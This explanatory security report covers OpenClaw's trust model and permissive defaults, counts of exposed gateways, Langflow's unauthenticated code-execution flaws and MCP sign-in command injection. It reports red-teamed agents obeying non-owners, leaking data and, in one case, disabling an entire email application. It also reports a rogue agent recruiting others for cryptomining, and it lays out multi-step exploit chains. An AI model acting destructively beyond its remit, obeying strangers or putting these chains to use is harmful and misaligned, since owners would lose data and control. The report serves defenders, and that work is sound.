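Steinberger's main defence is that "OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent." If the owner lets someone else talk to the agent, that person can use its tools too. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* applies this principle to vulnerability reports. The developers normally take no action on a report that assumes hostile users sharing one gateway, or on a prompt injection that does not also get past a login, a policy or the sandbox. They generally don't act on reports of attacks that require the gateway's access token either, because they already treat anyone who holds it as trusted.

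The rule is reasonable for a personal assistant. If someone gives a friend their laptop password, the friend's ability to read their files isn't a flaw in the laptop. The rule also gives developers a consistent way to handle twelve reports a day. CVE-2026-25253 clearly counts as a vulnerability under the rule, because it gave a stranger the token without the owner's consent.

But people use OpenClaw in groups, and the developers have adapted the rule to allow for this. In May 2026, OpenClaw's guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By July, the guidance also covered teams whose members trust each other. The August release, announced in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, added shared sessions in which colleagues can join or take over an agent's work.

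United Nations University, which built its own layer for sharing OpenClaw within an organisation, warns that the default session mode puts all conversations into one context. In a shared installation, one user's files and API keys can become visible to another, which may be a problem even among colleagues who trust each other. OpenClaw's developers would call this a deployment mistake and recommend separate gateways. Their advice is sound, but an employee whose keys leaked may not have chosen how OpenClaw was deployed.

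The sharpest argument over the rule concerns *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and attacking a group of OpenClaw agents. According to The Decoder, six agents ran on isolated virtual machines, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each had an email account, talked to people on Discord, ran shell commands and could rewrite its own configuration files.

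The study reports eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information. In one case, Natalie Shapira asked an agent to delete an email to keep its contents confidential. The agent replied that it could not, and when she pressed it for an alternative, it disabled the whole email application, according to Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*.

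Steinberger objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator rights ("sudo mode"), broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, then presented the results as what an ordinary user gets. He notes that the paper later acknowledged the disabled guardrails, but that the headlines did not change.

*Agents of Chaos* describes itself as exploratory red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for failures. It focuses on what happens when agents have tools, autonomy and several people to deal with. Its eleven cases are selected examples, so they can show that a failure is possible but can't be used to estimate how often ordinary owners will meet one.

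Steinberger is right that the set-up broke OpenClaw's rule, since strangers can't normally give orders to a personal assistant. The study also gave the agent broader administrator rights than an ordinary installation does. But his complaint about shell access and the missing sandbox is weak, because OpenClaw's documented defaults also let the agent run any command and leave the sandbox off. The isolated virtual machines gave the researchers more protection than owners get when they install OpenClaw on their own laptops. The email case could also happen without a hostile stranger, because an agent could respond just as destructively to a request from its owner.

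### The defaults of OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, which TechSpot identifies as version 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August. It was the project's largest update, and it gave the developers a chance to change what new owners get. They made installation easier by using accounts and keys already on the owner's computer and moving much of the configuration out of the initial set-up. The documentation for the new version lists these defaults:

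| Setting | Default | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | The agent's tools run directly on the host |
| Approval of commands | None required | The agent can run any command without asking |
| Access to other sessions | The whole gateway | An agent outside a sandbox can read other agents' conversations |
| Messages between agents | Allowed | An agent outside a sandbox can contact the others |
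| Network access in a Docker sandbox | None | This protects the owner only after they turn the sandbox on |

OpenClaw's developers have built much of the protection their critics want, but owners have to turn it on. An administrator can require a sandbox for people with a particular role, after which nobody can switch it off for those people's sessions. If the sandbox fails to start, OpenClaw blocks the commands instead of running them on the host. Owners can also turn on an automatic mode that reviews commands the normal policy does not cover.

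ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a local store for passwords and keys but does not encrypt them on disk. The store can keep a key out of the model's prompt, which reduces accidental leaks, but it offers less protection from an attacker who can run commands as the owner and read the owner's files.

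The developers have a real reason to leave the sandbox off, because a container without network access or the owner's files can't do much of the work people want from a personal assistant. Approval prompts interrupt tasks that are supposed to run unattended. Steinberger writes that earlier security fixes took some features away from ordinary users, mostly to prevent attacks that most of those users would never face.

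However, the default conflicts with the OpenClaw developers' own view of the model. An advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, concerns a tool that let an agent change the gateway's settings. Only the owner could give an agent access to this tool, but the developers still rated the flaw as high severity because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal". They replaced a list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. Yet the default settings still let the model run a shell command that edits the configuration file directly. Under OpenClaw's trust model, owners should treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator, so by default a model that the developers do not trust has a trusted operator's powers.

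Whether this default counts as a vulnerability depends on what the label is used for. A CVE normally identifies a program's failure to enforce some limit, so that people know to install a fix. By that standard, OpenClaw's default is a design choice, because the program works as documented. Steinberger is right that filing a CVE for every consequence of the default would make it harder for developers to find the reports they can act on.

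For an owner deciding whether to install OpenClaw, the default is also a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, a weakness that an attacker can use. Calling it a "design choice" explains who is responsible for the weakness but doesn't reduce it. A prompt injection in an email can lead to commands on the owner's computer even if every part of the program works as designed. Documentation helps only those who read it and understand the risk, and version 2.0 aims to get people to their first conversation with less set-up.

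Severity scores obscure this because they apply only to flaws. The write race in OpenShell scored as high as 9.6 because it let an attacker inside the sandbox change files outside it. On an installation with default settings, an attacker who controls the agent can change those files with an ordinary command, but that access has no severity score.

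## Counting OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet

OpenClaw's permissive defaults are most dangerous on a gateway that strangers can reach. In the first half of 2026, security companies scanned the internet for such gateways and published totals ranging from about 20,000 to almost 500,000. The totals differ mostly because the companies counted different things. Even an accurate total would not show how many gateways gave strangers access, because many required a token.

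### How a private gateway becomes public

A program that accepts network connections first binds to an address, which determines where those connections can come from. If it binds to the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. Binding to 0.0.0.0, which means every address the machine has, lets other machines connect too. On a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can usually connect.

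SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings of companies, claimed in February that OpenClaw binds to all addresses by default, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checks the claim against the source code and finds it true only of the set-up file for Docker, a widely used container system. A container has its own loopback address, so even the owner's browser could not reach a gateway bound to that address. The analysis is hardly neutral, since it belongs to a series that rejects all 59 of the outside claims it tests. However, anyone can check the default in the code, and OpenClaw's documentation matches its finding.

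Many owners expose the gateway to the internet themselves. An assistant that answers messages day and night needs an always-on machine, so people rent a cloud server and then want to use the control page from home. The safe way is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the server's gateway appear to run on the owner's computer. Binding the gateway to all of the server's network addresses takes less effort. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* attributes the exposure to owners who change the safe default.

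Most of the OpenClaw instances that scans find run on cloud servers. Hunt.io, which sells data for tracking attackers, looked up 2,500 exposed addresses for *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) and found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so the counts mostly leave out people who run OpenClaw on a laptop.

A gateway can also be exposed to the internet while bound to loopback. Owners often put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a web server that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same machine, every visitor's connection reaches the gateway from the loopback address. OpenClaw's developers allowed a loopback gateway to run without a login because they trusted the local machine. A proxy that adds no login can therefore give strangers the owner's access. ClawJacked exploited the same trust in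 local connections from inside a browser.

### How a scan recognises OpenClaw

Censys, an internet-scanning company, scans the whole public IPv4 address space, about four billion addresses (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Companies, governments and researchers use such scans to find vulnerable machines and attackers' servers (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). At each address the scanner tries a set of ports, the numbered entry points where programs accept connections. OpenClaw's default is port 18789, but any program can use that port, so the scanner also requests a page and compares the reply with known fingerprints.

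The simplest fingerprint for an OpenClaw instance is the title of its control page, which was first "Clawdbot Control", then "Moltbot Control", then "OpenClaw Control". Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 instances on 31 January, but its query matched only the two older titles, so it missed gateways that already had the new one.

Scanners can also match the small icon in the browser tab, the headers of a reply, or the text of the page. They usually compare hashes, short codes that are the same for identical files. The names of the page's script files change with each build, so they can reveal the version. Before version 2026.3.31, the control page also disclosed version details directly, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) lists as a medium-severity flaw.

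Hunt.io tried several fingerprints on one set of scan data in early February. Page titles matched 17,590 instances, headers 8,260 and page text about 6,800. The title count is more than twice the header count because Hunt.io searched for titles on every port but for headers only on OpenClaw's two default ports. On one of those ports, 18789, titles matched 8,258 instances, almost the same as the header total. Nearly all the other instances found by title were on ports 80 and 443, the normal ports for websites, where owners often run a proxy.

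Scans can also miss gateways whose owners use Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays traffic to a private machine without directly exposing the gateway's address. Censys knew of no authoritative figure for how many owners do this. Scans can overcount too, because a convincing decoy set up by researchers has the same page title as a real gateway.

### The published counts in order

Several of the counts come from secondhand reports. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) give the later Censys figures, from the company's October 2026 report. Claw Times repeats numbers that Etay Maor of the network-security company Cato Networks gave VentureBeat at the RSAC security conference. The blog CyberDesserts ran its own query on Censys data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count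 Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The security-ratings company Bitsight published its count in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and Cyera published one alongside its Claw Chain findings.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys | 2 | Control panels |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Instances with either of the two older page titles |
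| 3 February (published) | Hunt.io | 17,590 | Instances with any of the three page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Instances observed during the whole period |
| 9 February (published) | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances matched by icon; the report also gives 28,663 addresses |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Internet-exposed instances, a running count |
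| Spring | Cato Networks | 230,000, then almost 500,000 | Two live checks of Censys data, a week apart |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys data for four ports, limited to recent scans |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Control panels |
| Spring | Cyera | About 245,000 | Internet-reachable servers |
| July (apparently) | Censys | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

Only Censys has comparable figures over a longer period. Its count of exposed control panels rose from two, six days after the first release that included one, to 85,478 in early April, then fell by more than a third to 54,000. Sabin's article gives no separate date for the 54,000 figure, but the other AI data in the October report is from July. OpenClaw was then the second most exposed of the 44 AI products that Censys tracked, after the automation platform n8n.

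CyberDesserts concluded that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March. It compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and treated the two companies' methods as equivalent. But a week later, Censys' count had risen to nearly four times its January figure. CyberDesserts had searched only four ports, and all but 65 of its results were on port 18789, so it probably missed gateways on the ordinary web ports.

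Censys' figures also shift slightly when the company revises its methods. In a preview of the October report, Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 addresses with AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The final report gives 267,915, up from 164,088. Because the figure for October 2025 fell too, the company must have changed what it counted. A 10% difference between two of its totals therefore means little, but the number of OpenClaw panels fell by much more than that after April.

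SecurityScorecard's numbers are harder to interpret. According to Techzine, a search by page title found 24,034 instances, and the total had risen to 40,214 by the time the report was finished. The company had switched from searching by title to searching by icon, and only 23,505 of the larger group had an active control panel, which is close to the original count. The increase may therefore not be the real-time growth that Techzine describes. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the first 40,000 turned up within 24 hours of scanning, so the rising total may simply reflect how much of the internet the scanner had covered.

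The total then passed 135,000, according to The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. It later passed 220,000, a figure that Penligent, a security vendor, traces to the site Hackmag. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat research, attributes the growth to new users. They surely account for part of it, but Censys found far fewer panels two months later. SecurityScorecard also searched for certificates and domain names associated with the project, which can point to a server with no working gateway. The total would also grow if it kept addresses after they went offline. The company has not confirmed either explanation.

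Counts depend heavily on the search query, as Maor's figures show. He and CyberDesserts both used Censys data that spring, but his higher number is about eight times theirs. A doubling within one week is also hard to reconcile with the 85,478 panels that Censys reported for April. A broad search can match servers that only mention OpenClaw, or count one server several times if it answers on several ports. For control panels that responded, the best-supported range is roughly 55,000 to 85,000 between the end of March and July.

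### How many were open to remote code execution

SecurityScorecard classified 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution in its February report. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances but 45% of the 28,663 addresses, and news reports printed all three numbers without making clear which total the 12,812 was part of.

SecurityScorecard almost certainly meant the addresses. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) counts the 12,812 vulnerable installations among the 28,663 addresses and explains that the total passed 40,000 later in the research. If so, the 32% comes from dividing an early count of vulnerable installations by a later count of all installations. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* supports this reading with a slightly later snapshot of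 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. Dividing the first number by the second gives 35.4%, the same share that SecurityScorecard published on its own site.

The same reports also give a figure of 63%, which fits none of these totals, since 12,812 is 63% of about 20,300. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* describes 63% as vulnerable "in total" and mentions the RCE cases separately, so the percentage may include other weaknesses. It may also cover only installations whose version the scanner could read.

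The true share of outdated installations was probably above 45%. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, 78% of the instances still had one of the older page titles. Those titles predate the release that fixed the flaws SecurityScorecard cites.

Running a vulnerable version is not the same as being open to any passer-by, however. SecurityScorecard's report names three flaws, and none of them lets a stranger simply connect to a gateway and run commands:

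- CVE-2026-25253, the January link, requires the owner to open a web page.
- CVE-2026-25157 affects the Mac app and requires a malicious project path.
- CVE-2026-24763 is a way out of the Docker sandbox, so it is useful only to someone who can already influence what runs inside.

Turner calls the vulnerable installations "an open door or open window", which is too strong for these three flaws. The figure is better evidence that thousands of owners had put OpenClaw on the internet and not updated it. They may well have neglected other precautions too, but we can't tell that from a version number.

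Hunt.io went further and classed all of the roughly 17,500 instances it found as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253. It describes the flaw as a page that gives stored keys to anyone who requests them, which contradicts both the official record and its discoverers' accounts. Hunt.io's claim about vulnerability is therefore not useful, but its count of instances still is, because the count depends only on page titles.

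### From reachable to broken into

A gateway that is reachable from the internet but requires a token is roughly as exposed as a webmail login page. Most of the instances Censys saw in January required a token, though the company did not publish an exact share. Censys also warned in its October report, as Hinton notes, that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

A gateway without a login is far more dangerous. MITRE reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces in January. The researcher read the credentials for connected apps from OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to ask the agent to run its skills, and gained root access (full administrator rights) inside the container. The agent followed the researcher's instructions, so the researcher did not have to exploit a coding error.

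OpenClaw's developers tightened a startup check on 26 January. The gateway now needs a token or password to start on any address other than loopback, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*. Older installations may lack this protection. The check also can't detect a misconfigured proxy, because the gateway behind it can stay bound to loopback.

One researcher's search found hundreds of open interfaces, far fewer than the tens of thousands that are reachable, but the search was not a survey. Anyone who assumes that every exposed instance will suffer the damage an agent can do will greatly overstate the number of likely victims.

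News reports have often confused exposed instances with compromised ones. SecurityScorecard found 28,663 exposed addresses, which Çelebi (2026), writing for Dataconomy, reported as more than 28,000 systems that hackers had compromised. VPNCentral's figure of 30,000 "compromised" installations may have a similar origin, since Bitsight had observed about that many instances without claiming that anyone had broken into them.

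SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to "prior breach activity", and SiliconANGLE took this to mean that attackers had already compromised some of them. The link is weak evidence of an attack on OpenClaw. Cloud companies reassign IP addresses between customers, so an earlier breach may have involved a different machine. Even if it was the same machine, the attacker may have entered through other software, perhaps before the owner installed OpenClaw.

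### Evidence of attacks

Pillar Security's decoy, which received commands in OpenClaw's own protocol, is still the clearest sign that attackers targeted exposed gateways. Other measurements show a lot of probing but rarely a successful break-in. According to CyberDesserts, GreyNoise, which records internet-wide scanning, saw 9,993 addresses probe port 18789 on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. The port is not exclusive to OpenClaw, so some of that traffic may have had other targets. Security companies' scanners also have to contact the port to count gateways.

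Some attackers look for the credentials directly. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports that from 10 March, a sensor Bruneau runs for DShield, a volunteer network that collects records of attacks, received requests for files in which OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools keep settings and secrets. These requests bypass the gateway, but they succeed only if someone has accidentally published the folder containing them through a web server.

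Bruneau recorded 52 of these requests by 13 April, and all the ones he could find in DShield's data came from a single address, which had been scanning his sensor for other things since January. One persistent scanner had therefore added AI tools to its list of targets. This is much less than a wave of attacks, but adding a file name to the list takes almost no effort.

An exposed gateway is also useful to attackers who have no interest in the owner's data. In February, Turner predicted that criminals would assemble hijacked agents into a botnet, a large group of machines under one attacker's control, possibly to mine cryptocurrency. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that a malicious AI agent had searched for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptomining operation. This is close to what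 Turner described, but an exposed model is a different target from an OpenClaw gateway. The case is therefore better evidence that attackers have automated the search for exposed AI systems than that they have taken over many OpenClaw installations.

Closing the gateway's port does not protect the rest of the server. In *Имя агента стало подсказкой для взломщиков* ("The agent's name has become a clue for hackers"), Antipov (2026) reported in December that automated programs were guessing SSH passwords for accounts named "claude" and "openclaw". Popular set-up guides had unintentionally made this easier. An attacker who guesses the password can log in as that user and, if the agent runs under the same account, read its files and credentials. CyberDesserts found SSH open on most of the machines in its March count. If an owner later hid the gateway but left SSH open with a weak password, the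 server would have dropped out of the exposure figures but still been easy to break into.

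## Langflow: repeated flaws that needed no login

Langflow is an open-source server on which teams build agents and automated workflows in a browser. IBM handles reports of its vulnerabilities. Between April 2025 and October 2026, researchers and IBM disclosed several flaws in it. Unlike the OpenClaw flaws in SecurityScorecard's count, these let anyone who could connect to the server run code on it without an account. Two could still be exploited after the developers had tried to fix them.

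### A server that runs its users' code

A Langflow user drags components onto a page and connects them into a flow. In a flow for customer support, one component might receive a question, another search the company's documents, and a third send the question and the search results to a language model. Each component is Python code. Users can edit that code or write their own components, and the server runs what they write. An IBM *Security Bulletin* describes writing custom components as part of normal development.

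In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025), who works for Horizon3, a seller of automated attack tests, describes Langflow as offering "remote code execution as a feature". He notes that Langflow deliberately has no sandbox for the code its users run, so only the login separates a visitor from control of the server. Langflow distinguishes superusers, who have full administrative rights, from ordinary users, but Sunkavally sees little point in the distinction when both can run code on the machine. He also doubts four Langflow CVEs from 2024, because they seem to assume a server without a login or an attacker who already has one. OpenClaw's developers reject many vulnerability reports for much the same reason.

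Langflow has a setting called automatic login that signs in every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes a warning in Langflow's code that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". The setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026.

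### 2025: running code in order to check it

Sunkavally and his colleagues wanted to know what someone without a login could do to a Langflow server that required one. Within minutes of opening the source code, they found an endpoint (an address on the server that handles one kind of request) that checked components' Python code without requiring a login. This flaw became CVE-2025-3248.

The endpoint picked out the import statements and function definitions in the code it received and had Python process only those. Defining a function normally doesn't run the instructions inside it, but Python does evaluate some parts of the definition immediately, including the default values of arguments and any decorators, which are expressions placed above a function to modify it. An attacker could put a command in either place, and Langflow would run it while checking the code. The server returned the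 command's output in an error message, so the attacker could read it. In one test, that output included the superuser's name and password.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login for the endpoint, but the endpoint still ran the code it checked. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), any logged-in user of versions up to 1.10.0 could use it to run commands on the server. By 2026, IBM was treating this as a separate critical vulnerability. Its CVSS score is 9.9, while the original flaw's is 9.8. The newer score is higher, even though the attacker needs an account, because it includes damage beyond Langflow itself.

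Horizon3 reported the original flaw on 22 February 2025 and had to follow up with the developers through several channels. The developers merged the fix on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March. For those 26 days, anyone could see in the public code what they had fixed, while people running the released version were still vulnerable.

### March 2026: a public page that accepted a visitor's code

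A company can make a flow public to let anyone with the link use its chatbot, so the endpoint that prepares public flows has to work without a login. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the official GitHub advisory, explains the flaw in this endpoint, CVE-2026-33017. A visitor could attach their own flow to the request, and the server would prepare that flow instead of the one the company had saved. Flows contain Python code, so the visitor could supply any program. The server ran parts of it while assembling the flow, before the flow itself started.

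The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which is often in the shared link, and a cookie that could contain any text. If automatic login was on, they could instead sign in as superuser and create a public flow themselves. The attack in the advisory worked in all six test runs on version 1.7.3.

Requiring a login would shut out the people public flows are for, so the advisory recommended fixing the flaw by making the endpoint ignore any flow a visitor sends and always load the saved one. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), which carries the text of the CVE record, lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version. But Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes the same endpoint accepting a visitor's Python code in versions before 1.9.2. IBM's advisory of 14 July 2026 then reported that attackers could still run code through the endpoint because a list of forbidden items was incomplete. Version 1.10.2 fixed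 that problem.

OpenClaw's command filter had failed in the same way. Langflow would not have needed a filter if it had accepted no code from visitors.

### July to October 2026: a login for anyone who asked

The March advisory mentioned automatic login only as something that made the attack easier, but in July IBM gave it its own CVE, CVE-2026-9103. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), a default installation gave a superuser access token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach it over the network. Langflow's rules on which websites could read its replies were also too loose, so a malicious site might have collected a token through a visitor's browser.

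A second IBM *Security Bulletin* (2026), published the same day, describes how an attacker could use the token to get around the 2025 fix (CVE-2026-9198). The attacker requested a token, then used it to send code to the endpoint that had required a login since version 1.3.0. The 2025 fix worked on the server that Sunkavally's team tested, which had the login turned on, but on a default server it only added a request to the attack.

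IBM recommended version 1.10.1 for both flaws. Langflow can also act as an MCP server, with its flows as the tools. On 21 August, IBM (2026) reported that Langflow still treated programs as superusers if they connected over MCP without logging in, and described the problem as an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. Version 1.11.2 corrected it.

On 28 October, IBM disclosed two more flaws that needed no account, both with a score of 9.8. CVE-2026-93680 was a failure of authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let an attacker run code. IBM called one of the flaws in the bulletin "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". It described another as remote code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", which means asking an MCP server to list its tools. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how an attacker could combine the two:

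1. The attacker requests an automatic login, and the server returns a full superuser session.
2. With that session, the attacker connects to Langflow over MCP and lists the available tools, some of which can create and run flows.
3. The attacker creates or edits a flow and puts their own Python code in a component.
4. Langflow runs the component with the server's permissions.

According to Trent, the earlier fixes had shortened sessions but still gave them to anonymous visitors. A shorter session barely hinders an attacker, who can run a command in moments and request another session when the first expires.

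Trent's account is more detailed than IBM's published wording. The Hacker News points out that IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were vulnerable. A module in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, provides public evidence for the first half of the chain. It connects to a Langflow server over MCP without credentials and lists the server's tools, but does not run any code. Its author tested it with automatic login on.

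Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default. Operators who noticed the release had six days to update before the disclosure. Version 1.12.8, the latest 1.12 release, came out the same day as 1.13.0 but still had both flaws, so updating to it gave no protection. IBM offered no workaround.

Before updating, operators who relied on automatic login need to set up their account for password sign-in, or they may lock themselves out. Reinstalling Langflow to get back in can delete their flows. An operator who finds this daunting may put off the update and leave the server open to attack.

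### How quickly attackers arrived

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of attacks. By 30 October 2026, the catalogue included six Langflow flaws. The date of a listing shows when CISA was satisfied that attacks had taken place, so the first attack may have come much earlier.

| Flaw | Made public | Added to CISA's catalogue | Time between |
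|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 28 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 2 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 33 days |
| The October pair | 28 October 2026 | Not listed by 30 October | – |

The dates of the first three listings come from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that the August addition was CVE-2026-9198.

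SC Media reports that decoy Langflow servers run by the cloud-security company Sysdig received the first scan for CVE-2026-33017 at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, about 20 hours after GitHub published the advisory. Six IP addresses attacked the decoys within 48 hours. Four of them sent identical code within minutes of each other, and Sysdig suspects that one operator controlled all four, so the first wave may have involved only three attackers.

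Sysdig concluded that attackers now often exploit such flaws within hours, before anyone has published working attack code. This case supports the claim about speed but not the one about attack code, because the official advisory included a working attack from the day it appeared. The first scanners may well have adapted that attack, since their code began with the kind of statement that the advisory said would run early. They still acted long before the developers delivered a fix in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec dates to 14 April, four weeks after the disclosure. Operators who waited for that version had to block outside access in the meantime.

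The attackers mostly seem to have wanted credentials. A Langflow server often holds keys for model providers, database passwords and connections to a company's internal systems. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security vendor Acalvio, told SC Media that attackers were collecting API keys and database credentials and using Langflow to get into connected systems. A social media post from November 2026, which Intruder reproduces, describes an attacker using the 2025 flaw on a decoy 19 months after the flaw was disclosed. The attacker wanted keys for AI services, and the attacker's address had also appeared in a campaign that Microsoft linked to AI agents searching for leaked secrets. Trent says criminals also used the 2025 flaw in ransomware attacks.

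Another flaw that needed no login, CVE-2026-33497, let visitors read files on the server through a feature for downloading profile pictures. These files included the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key could forge tokens that the server would accept until the operator replaced the key, even if Langflow had been updated. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users, saw requests matching this attack from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August 2026. It had started looking for them only on 3 August, so it may have missed earlier attacks. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that needed no login, CVE-2026-0768, which let strangers run Python code.

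Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, found no reports of attacks on the two October flaws by 3 November. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that there were none, because public records can lag behind attacks. For example, CISA had not listed CVE-2026-33497 by 27 August, eight days after CrowdSec first saw attempts to exploit it.

### No click and no model

Attacking Langflow requires less help from the victim than attacking a personal agent. The one-click attack on OpenClaw required the owner to open a web page, a prompt injection works only if the model follows it, and a malicious skill works only if someone installs it. On Langflow, the attacker only has to send a few requests to the server. In the March attack, the code ran before the flow could call a language model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it.

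This is why IBM's two July flaws score 9.8 and the OpenClaw link flaw scores only 8.8. The attack is also easier to automate, because a scanner can try it on every Langflow server it finds.

Langflow has far fewer exposed servers than OpenClaw. Censys data showed just over 500 in April 2025, according to Sunkavally. A year later, tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels were exposed. Yet attacks on Langflow are much better documented. Its flaws are easier to exploit, but attacks on them are also easier to observe, because decoy servers can record them.

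Some Langflow attacks do involve a model. IBM's October bulletin included CVE-2026-110193, which requires an ordinary account. The attacker gets Langflow's built-in AI assistant to generate or submit code that runs commands on the server.

Sunkavally advises operators who must expose Langflow to put it on an isolated network or behind their company's single sign-on, the one login that employees use for many services. With single sign-on, visitors have to pass a login that Langflow's own settings cannot switch off. This would stop strangers from reaching any of the flaws described here, but also from using a public chatbot, so a company that wants one has to leave at least part of the server open.

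## Connectors and project files that start programs on a developer's machine

The attackers who broke into Langflow needed a server they could reach. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually accepts no connections from the internet, but it starts programs listed in settings files, which other people can sometimes write.

To add a local MCP server, the user enters a program's name and arguments in a settings file. The harness runs the program and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio). According to Cantina, a security company, the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP support, take the name and arguments and start the process on the user's machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the entry contains a command unrelated to MCP, the SDK returns an error only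 after the command has run. Anyone who controls the entry can therefore choose what runs on the machine.

### Sign-in addresses from hostile servers

A remote MCP server should not have this power, because it runs on someone else's computer and only exchanges messages with the harness. In 2025, many harnesses could connect only to local servers, so people used mcp-remote, a small program that the harness starts like a local server and that relays messages to a remote one. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a hostile remote server could use it to run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2025-6514):

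1. mcp-remote connected to the server, which replied that the user had to sign in.
2. mcp-remote asked for the address of the login page, and the server supplied one. This is a normal step in OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without holding the password.
3. mcp-remote gave the address to a widely used package called "open", which opens web pages in the browser.
4. On Windows, the package put the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. If the attacker had hidden a command in the address, PowerShell ran it.

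At first JFrog's researchers could start a program this way but not give it instructions, because a web address can't contain spaces. They got around this by replacing "http" at the start of the address with an invented scheme. On Macs and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over what the programs did.

The victim had to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or use an unencrypted connection on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic.

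Fifteen months later, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent made by Anomaly, turned out to have almost the same flaw. The table draws on JFrog's account and The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026).

| | mcp-remote | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| What starts the attack | Connecting to the server | The developer starts a sign-in |
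| Windows | Attacker can run any command | Attacker can run any command, also in Windows Subsystem for Linux |
| Mac and ordinary Linux | Attacker can start programs, with limited control | Not affected |
| Vulnerable versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 |
| CVE | CVE-2025-6514 | None |
| Severity | 9.6 | 9.8, proposed by the finder |

OpenCode used the same "open" package. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and the package's developers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode stayed on an older release. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, proposed a severity score of 9.8, but that looks too high for an attack that begins only when a developer chooses to sign in.

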